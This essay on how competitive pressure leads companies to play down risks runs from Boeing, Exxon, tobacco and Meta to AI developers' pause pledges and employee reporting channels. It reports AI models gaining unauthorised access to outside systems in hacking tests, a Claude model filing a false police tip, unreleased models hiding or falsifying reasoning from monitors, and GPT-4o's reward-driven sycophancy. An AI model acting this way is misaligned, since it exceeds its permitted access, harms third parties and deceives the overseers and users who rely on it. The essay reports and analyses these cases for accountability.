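Boeing's internal emails show how a company under competitive pressure handled a risk. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it and some of its language is harsh, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quote them extensively.

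In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for over a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for an entirely new plane.

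The new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights that crashed, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

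Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing recognised early on that MCAS, a flight-control system on the MAX, might lead the FAA to require the training.

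Some employees saw parts of the danger years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, an engineer asked whether it was a safety issue that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the system and gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim.

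Boeing told the FAA much less than this. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and got it. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. (The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

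The FAA also relied on certain Boeing employees to check the plane on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Some employees in this role complained of undue pressure in a company survey.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the programme's general manager that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Pierson later testified that when they met, he told the manager the military would halt production over problems like these, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production.

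Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not conceal MCAS from regulators, but say it played the system down. Boeing also said no rule required it to share the documents containing the ten-second result, and an FAA draft review found no breach of regulations. After the committee published its findings, Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

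Competition explains the hurry and the reluctance to mention anything that might require training, but it can't explain everything. The chief engineer who approved the redesign said he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, could activate repeatedly or had caused trouble in the simulator. His account fits structural secrecy, in which warnings don't reach senior people, better than a decision to accept a risk. Boeing also had the money for tests, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Its choices ended up hurting it financially, as by January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the most it stood to lose on the Southwest contract.

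### Pledges to pause alone

AI companies have been more open than Boeing about how competition affects their safety decisions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, a pledge that covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

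Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that companies could not provide some of the strongest safeguards without help. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

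Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he expected to decide badly once he heard the Sirens. The same reasoning supports keeping a binding pledge, since commercial pressure will be strongest when the company has to decide whether to stop.

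The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that is close can make a good case that it has contained the risk. Neither applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

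OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic could answer that it published the change and its reasons instead of quietly lowering the standard. That is a fair defense of its honesty, but it doesn't restore the value of the pledge. An employee who relied on the old policy to argue for a pause has lost the best argument available.

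### "Better us than them"

These exceptions rest on the belief that a careful company must stay in front, because a careless one will take its place if it stops. One commenter on Kovarik's argument thought this belief explains why employees go along with risky decisions at least as much as fear of speaking up does. The commenter also found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe theirs is the responsible one, when they can't all be right.

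Governments also cite competition as a reason not to pause. In September 2026, according to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Within Anthropic, people who agreed about the danger judged the company's conduct differently. Jacob Coxon said on leaving that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, while Evan Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

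The argument depends largely on whether the careful company's model replaces a rival's or adds to it. Suppose a rival's model carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and the careful company's carries 19%. If the careful company's model replaces the rival's, the world is slightly safer. If both companies build their models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 35%. The argument is therefore weaker if rivals keep building at the same speed, or speed up, whenever the careful company releases something new.

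The argument also depends on the careful company improving how others behave. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents. But Anthropic's example could presumably also lead others to weaken their commitments. If competitors now drop their own pledges and cite Anthropic, that would be a reason to doubt the argument. So would lobbying against rules that bind every company equally, since such rules would remove the disadvantage of being careful.

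How much a pause sets a company back is partly an empirical question. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in and still released Astra in September, to widespread claims of a major advance. The short, partial pause evidently didn't ruin the company. This is little evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, but it is a reason to doubt that every delay means conceding to competitors.

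The most direct test of the argument that staying ahead gives a company time for safety is what the company does when it is ahead. If it has a clear lead, it should use some of that time to take precautions. Its leaders should also be able to say what level of risk they would refuse to impose even if their rivals carried on. Without such a limit, the argument would justify almost any risk as long as someone else's was slightly worse.

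None of this gives a company a reason to play down the danger. If it can't safely stop alone, it needs governments and competitors to understand why everyone should slow down, which is also what AI company staff asked for in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's February policy partly reflects this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with power over who sits on the board. Most Anthropic staff can read the unredacted final report, so they can check whether the public version admits the same risk.

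## Checking whether a company's statements match what it knows

Competition gives a company a motive to play down a risk, but to show that it has done so, someone has to compare what the company said with what its people knew at the time. Employees can make this comparison before they decide whether to raise a concern. Journalists and regulators can make it too if they can get the documents.

### The procedure

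The check starts with a record of the exact public statement, who made it, to whom and on what date. The wording determines what would make the statement false. "We have found no evidence of harm" is false only if somebody at the company had already found some, whereas "our model is safe" can be false even if nobody has looked. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

The next step is to find the evidence that the company held on that date, such as test results, internal reports and messages. Later evidence doesn't count, however damning it is. For example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered in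 August that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The July count was wrong, but by Anthropic's account nobody there knew it at the time.

The next step is to find out who had seen the evidence, using email recipient lists, replies and meeting notes. If the speaker had read a worrying result, a reassuring statement is hard to excuse. If the result never got past a team two levels down, the company has a problem with how it passes on information. OpenAI says it had this problem before the Hugging Face break-in.

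The last step is to check whether the mismatch has an innocent explanation. Staff may have disagreed, in which case one alarming memo doesn't represent what the company knew, so it helps to read the replies and find out what most of the specialists thought. The evidence may also have been weak, though that excuse is less convincing if the company publicised favourable findings of similar quality. Or the company may have had a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as an unfixed security flaw. That can justify silence, but not saying the opposite of what the evidence shows.

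Evidence that a company's statement didn't match what it knew is strong if dated documents contradict the dated statement and the speaker had seen them. It is moderate if one of these elements is missing, and weak if it consists only of testimony or inference.

### Exxon's climate forecasts

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) made this kind of comparison for the oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil after merging with Mobil in 1999. Journalists had already uncovered memos from 1977 onwards in which Exxon's scientists warned executives about global warming. Supran and his colleagues assessed how accurate the scientists' forecasts had been.

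They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for forecasts of global temperature and found 16. These appeared in seven internal memos and five papers dated between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academics. The other four came from outside research that the scientists had reported.

The researchers compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, in two ways. One was simply the warming per decade. The other allowed for the fact that a good climate model will give a wrong answer if someone feeds it the wrong emissions. For this they calculated

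implied warming from doubled CO<sub>2</sub> = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the heating effect of doubling CO<sub>2</sub>. A forecast passed if its difference from the real trend was within the margin of error (a 95% confidence interval that included zero). Ten of the 16 forecasts passed on the first measure and 12 on the second. Some graphs contained several scenarios, and if each graph or table counts only once, the results are 10 out of 12 and 9 out of 12. This is where the study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from.

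A vague forecast can pass such a test easily, so the researchers also gave each one a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no warming scores zero. Exxon's 16 forecasts averaged 67% on both measures, against 69% for 18 academic and government forecasts from the same era. Forecasts from its own models scored slightly higher, at 72% and 75%.

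The comparison with academic forecasts shows that Exxon's evidence was about as good as anyone's at the time, so it's hard to argue that the company ignored its scientists because their work was poor. The accuracy of Exxon's forecasts is less useful. It doesn't by itself show what the company knew, because Exxon couldn't have known in 1982 that the forecasts would come true.

Supran and his colleagues then set the company's public statements against its own research.

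| Public statement | What the company's scientists had found |
|---|---|
| 1999: chief executive Lee Raymond says climate projections come from "completely unproven" models or speculation | Forecasts since 1977 had consistently shown warming, with about as much uncertainty as academic ones |
| 2004: the company says scientific uncertainty limits its ability to determine the human role in recent warming | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 had predicted that this role would become detectable around 2000 |
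| 2015: chief executive Rex Tillerson says models aren't good enough to compare the effects of 600 and 450 parts per million of CO<sub>2</sub> | A 1982 forecast implied a difference of 1.3°C |

Exxon's managers had seen at least some of this research. A scientist briefed the company's management committee in 1977, and the 1982 forecast was in a confidential briefing that went to many managers. A 1988 memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The evidence is strong that the company contradicted its own research, but only moderate that each speaker knew it. Tillerson, for example, was speaking 33 years after the 1982 briefing, and a comparison of documents can't show that he had read it.

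Exxon rejects this conclusion. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that the company's understanding developed along with that of other scientists (Fortune, 2023). He accused critics of presenting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Common Dreams). He also pointed out that Exxon's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed (Scientific American). In response to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, ExxonMobil said that activists had paid for and written it, and that the company's statements had been consistent with its understanding of the science.

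The published papers are a good defence against the charge that Exxon hid its research, since five of the 12 documents with forecasts were public, but they don't help to explain statements that contradicted them. The policy debates would be a better explanation if some of Exxon's scientists had thought human-caused warming wouldn't happen, but Supran and his colleagues found none who suggested this. Supran's group isn't neutral, as two of its members had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Other people can repeat the group's calculations, though, so its choice of documents and quotations deserves more scrutiny than its arithmetic.

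One of Exxon's objections, made by Vijay Swarup, was that the earlier study blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. The objection is fair in principle, since one company's research doesn't show what another knew. Supran (2020) replied that the study had attributed each advertisement to the right company.

A gap between what a company knows and what it says isn't necessarily fraud. Exxon won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes.

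### Where a court found intent

American tobacco companies lost in court. In 1953, the presidents of several of them met to plan a response to growing fears about smoking. The next January, the companies placed a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that nobody had proved cigarettes cause lung cancer, and they kept to that position for more than forty years. The appeal ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) describes evidence that they acknowledged internally that smoking causes disease. They also had a reason not to admit that nicotine was addictive. An industry memo quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because it would undermine the argument that people smoke by choice.

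The trial lasted nine months, with testimony from 84 witnesses in person and 162 in writing, and almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 the judge found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers, but she found no proof of the government's claim that they had deliberately avoided selling less dangerous designs. The appeal court upheld the finding of fraud. *Compromise or Capitulation?* quotes the passage in which the court ruled out honest mistakes because the companies had "made the statements with intent to deceive".

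This case was stronger than Exxon's because the government could compel the companies to hand over documents and could question people under oath. But more than fifty years passed between the first advertisement and the verdict. People worried about an AI model can't wait that long, so they will usually have to act on less evidence than a court would require.

### Jacob Coxon's claim about private fear

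Outsiders have few internal documents from AI companies, so they often have to rely on what employees say. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months there, having previously worked at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear ...". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he also wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes, whereas Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

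Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon about what staff fear. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But in the posts Axios quoted, neither said that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which is the part of Coxon's claim that would amount to a knowledge gap.

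His claim is difficult to check because he didn't identify an executive, a private remark or a particular public statement. Some leaders had already given frightening estimates in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. An executive can also be afraid without having any finding to disclose. Showing a gap between what an executive says privately and publicly would require a record such as a dated message giving a much higher estimate than the executive gave the press that month, along with the evidence behind it.

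Coxon's post is therefore weak evidence that any particular leader misled the public, but it is a good reason to look for better evidence, because he had worked at both companies and two senior colleagues supported him under their own names. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which counts against some people's suspicion that the post was a marketing stunt.

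The post had more than 150 million views within days. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that week, warned that companies could lose control of AI very soon. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the post as part of a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

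Anthropic declined to comment on Sacks's demand. It told CNBC that it had always been open about AI's risks as well as its benefits. The company had gone public by late November, and a company that goes public has to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus, as Nolan notes. A prospectus is a much better statement to check than an interview because it is dated, lawyers have reviewed the wording, and the company can face legal claims if it misleads investors.

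### The November report on unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

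OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither answer contradicts the employees' account of the models.

Two dozen sources make it unlikely that Mills was relying on one disgruntled person. But readers can't tell how many of them worked at each company, how many had tested the models themselves or whether several were repeating the same rumour. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist, so the number is weak evidence of what most staff think. Sources whose jobs are at risk have good reasons to stay anonymous, so it helps to ask them for details that others can check. The claim about hidden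 reasoning is one such detail, because anyone with access to the test results could compare them with what the companies later publish about these models.

Coxon describes executives as more frightened than they admit, while several of Mills's sources think executives don't grasp the danger. Both could be true if executives worry about superintelligence in general but know too little about the models their staff are testing now. In that case, even a frank interview with the chief executive would miss information that only the staff have.

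### Comparing words with conduct

Outsiders who can't see internal evidence can still compare what leaders say with what they do. The Future of Life Institute made this comparison and concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less on safety than their rhetoric suggests. It called the companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and it urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make their positions on legislation match what they say about safety.

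Calls for a pause illustrate the difference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at once on terms others could verify. No company offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause.

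This sort of comparison can't show what a company knows, though. A company may lobby against a safety bill because it is hiding something, because it wants to make money or because the bill is badly written.

### Three disputed cases

**Meta's research on young users.** In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. That September the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. In a 2019 slide, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The Journal reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it.

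The company, then called Facebook, answered that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It said that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. It also said that some of the studies were very small, and a survey of this kind can't establish what caused the girls' problems.

A court filing by American school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, describes a 2020 experiment in which Meta's researchers found that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the project, and the filing accuses it of later telling Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, which is possible, since people who know they have quit may feel better because they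 expect to. The study was also about Facebook rather than Instagram, and the filing includes only documents the plaintiffs selected.

There is strong evidence that Meta softened its findings in public, because the internal research came before its public statements and had reached top executives. The evidence that Meta knew it was causing harm is moderate.

**OpenAI's economic research.** Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy, according to four people familiar with the matter. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One economist who left, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Afterwards, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff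 that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI said its economists do rigorous work on the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's scope.

A company can choose its research topics without deceiving anyone, and the article didn't identify a finding that OpenAI had suppressed or a public statement that OpenAI knew to be false. The evidence of a knowledge gap is therefore weak, though Cunningham's message is more than a rumour. The evidence would be much stronger if someone produced a finished draft with unwelcome results and a record of why it never came out. Even without such a draft, OpenAI's economists could compare the share of favourable drafts that the company published with the share of unfavourable ones.

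**Claude's false tip to the police.** On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had never reached investigators. The police complained that Anthropic had not told them for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

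In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic said that the cases of this behaviour it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is a legitimate use of secrecy.

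The statement most worth checking is Anthropic's earlier one, from 9 September, that it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four hacking incidents. The false tip doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in, but it might seem to if someone remembered the statement as "Anthropic found nothing else." Anthropic also seems not to have known about the tip when it made the statement. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after it happened. If that second-hand account is right, Anthropic found out after 18 September and told the police within 19 days.

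There is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic was slow to notice what its model had done, but only weak evidence that it concealed the tip. Whether it was also slow to tell the police depends on when someone at Anthropic first read the transcript. A delay of two days would be reasonable, but nearly three weeks would need an explanation.

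## Raising a concern with managers and through formal reporting lines

An employee who finds that a company's statements don't match its evidence will usually tell a manager first. Managers can fix many problems without involving anyone else. If they do nothing, a clear written warning at least leaves a dated record of who knew of the risk. Jacob Coxon's claim about executives' private fears lacked such a record.

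### Preparing the concern

An employee who is worried about a model should send their manager a note with a claim that someone else could test, because a manager can't do much with a general worry. The note should include the evidence, including any results that point the other way. It should also name the decision that the claim affects, such as a release or a sentence in a public report, and say when the company will make it. Without a date, a busy manager can agree that the problem is serious and still leave it until after the launch. The employee should also ask for a written answer.

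> The new model encouraged the user to stop taking prescribed medication in 19 of 50 test conversations, compared with 4 for the current model. I ran each conversation only once, so the figures may change, but I doubt the difference will disappear. The transcripts are in the launch folder. We decide on Thursday whether to launch, and the draft release notes say that health answers have improved. Could you tell me in writing by Wednesday whether we will fix this first or go ahead, and who is making that decision?

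The release notes would be misleading even if the company had good reasons to launch, so it helps to raise them as a separate concern. If the manager decides to go ahead, the employee should find out why, because more tests could settle a dispute about the figures but not one about how much harm is acceptable. If the manager answers in conversation, the employee can follow up with a short email setting out what the manager said.

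The employee also needs to keep a record without breaking company rules. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) counts it as misconduct to take documents outside the company's IT system (unless the law protects this), use unapproved communication channels or leak to the media. Someone who forwards test results to a personal account could therefore be investigated. It is safer to leave the evidence where it is and write down its location, who received the warning, when, and what they replied.

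Even private notes can contain confidential information, and people who lose their jobs usually lose access to company systems at once. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, recommends seeing an independent lawyer before making any high-stakes report. A lawyer can advise on what the employee may lawfully keep.

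### What makes managers act

Researchers who study "employee voice" (attempts by staff to improve or correct how their organisation works) have found that managers respond to more than the evidence. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), by Ethan Burris, reports a field study and two experiments. Managers rated people who challenged existing practice as worse performers than people who spoke in support of it, and were less willing to back their ideas. They saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal.

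A safety warning is nearly always a challenge, but an employee can make it less threatening by connecting it to a promise the company has already made, such as its safety framework, and by assuming that the manager wants to keep that promise. The employee should still state the finding bluntly. If they play down the numbers to be polite, the manager may play them down further when passing them on.

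James Detert and Amy Edmondson describe the unspoken rules that people follow at work in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). Many employees believe that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public. Good data helps, but someone who waits for proof may raise the concern too late to affect the decision, so it is better to report weak evidence early and say that it is weak.

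The choice of manager matters too. Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain for *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). Employees spoke up more to managers they considered open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing so. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input and took a harsher view of employees who spoke up. An employee whose boss is insecure, or personally responsible for the launch, might do better to start with someone on the safety team.

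Most of this research concerns everyday improvements, so we can't infer from it how a manager will treat a warning that would delay a major release. Companies can also reject good proposals. Meta employees warned that adults with a sexual interest in children were exploiting Instagram accounts that parents ran for their daughters. They suggested requiring these parents to register so that the company could monitor the accounts closely. Meta introduced an automated system instead, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in *The recent debacles at Boeing and Meta highlight the dangers* (MacLellan, 2024). Meta said it blocked accounts that behaved suspiciously from using its tools for making money.

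### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's handling of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows how good test results can outweigh staff doubts. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained its decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't identify it as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company considered holding the update back after hearing the testers'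 impressions, but launched it because the trial users had responded well.

Those users' approval was poor evidence on this point. OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like agreeable answers, so a model could do well in a trial by being sycophantic. The testers needed to argue that the trial would look good whether or not they were right. They could also have put the same mistaken beliefs to the old and new versions and counted how often each one agreed. That would have taken perhaps an afternoon and given the decision-makers a number to compare with the others.

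By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only indirect or a matter of judgement and other results looked good.

In fairness to the decision-makers, testers' impressions are hard to use. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, it was reasonable to give their doubts little weight. A company could measure how reliable testers' doubts are by asking them to write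 down a prediction before each launch and checking it a month later.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection identified a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police and some urged managers to do so. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

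OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk. Summaries of the Journal's story differ on who decided against calling the police. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the employees who debated it. Depending on which account is correct, either the employees misjudged a hard case or managers with the authority to act on their warning rejected it.

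OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would refer the account to the police "if it were discovered today", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April 2026.

One tragedy can't show that the old threshold was wrong. Many people write about violence without ever committing any, and reporting them all would subject innocent users to police attention. To judge the threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had seen and what their users went on to do. But the company's later statement suggests that the rule, not a lack of evidence, prevented a report to police. "Imminent" is a demanding standard for chat logs, which may show what someone is thinking about but seldom when they will act. An employee whose concern falls just short of a threshold should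 therefore raise both whether the case meets the rule and whether the rule is right. The second question has to go to someone who can change the rule, since the person who applies it may not have that power.

### A formal report at OpenAI

If a manager doesn't answer, or is part of the problem, an employee can use a formal reporting line. OpenAI's staff can go to its compliance, legal or human resources teams, or to its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it cannot access data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but it can exchange messages with them. It prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because these are hard to assess without the technical context.

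OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it classes the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to investigators, who collect documents, interview the people involved and decide whether anyone broke a law or a policy. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee. The investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether they have suffered for speaking up.

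OpenAI sets no such deadlines for an AI safety concern. The compliance team and relevant experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they think so, the matter can end there. Otherwise they can take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI tells the employee when the review is over, but stresses that the review is not a formal investigation and may not fully satisfy the employee.

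Checking whether the right people have enough information is a sensible way to handle honest disagreement, since an investigator can't determine whether a model is safe enough by interviewing people. It works badly when leaders have read a worrying result and play it down in public, because they already have the information and the review ends without addressing the problem. However, OpenAI counts intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an employee who has evidence of one should say so plainly, as that could lead to a proper investigation.

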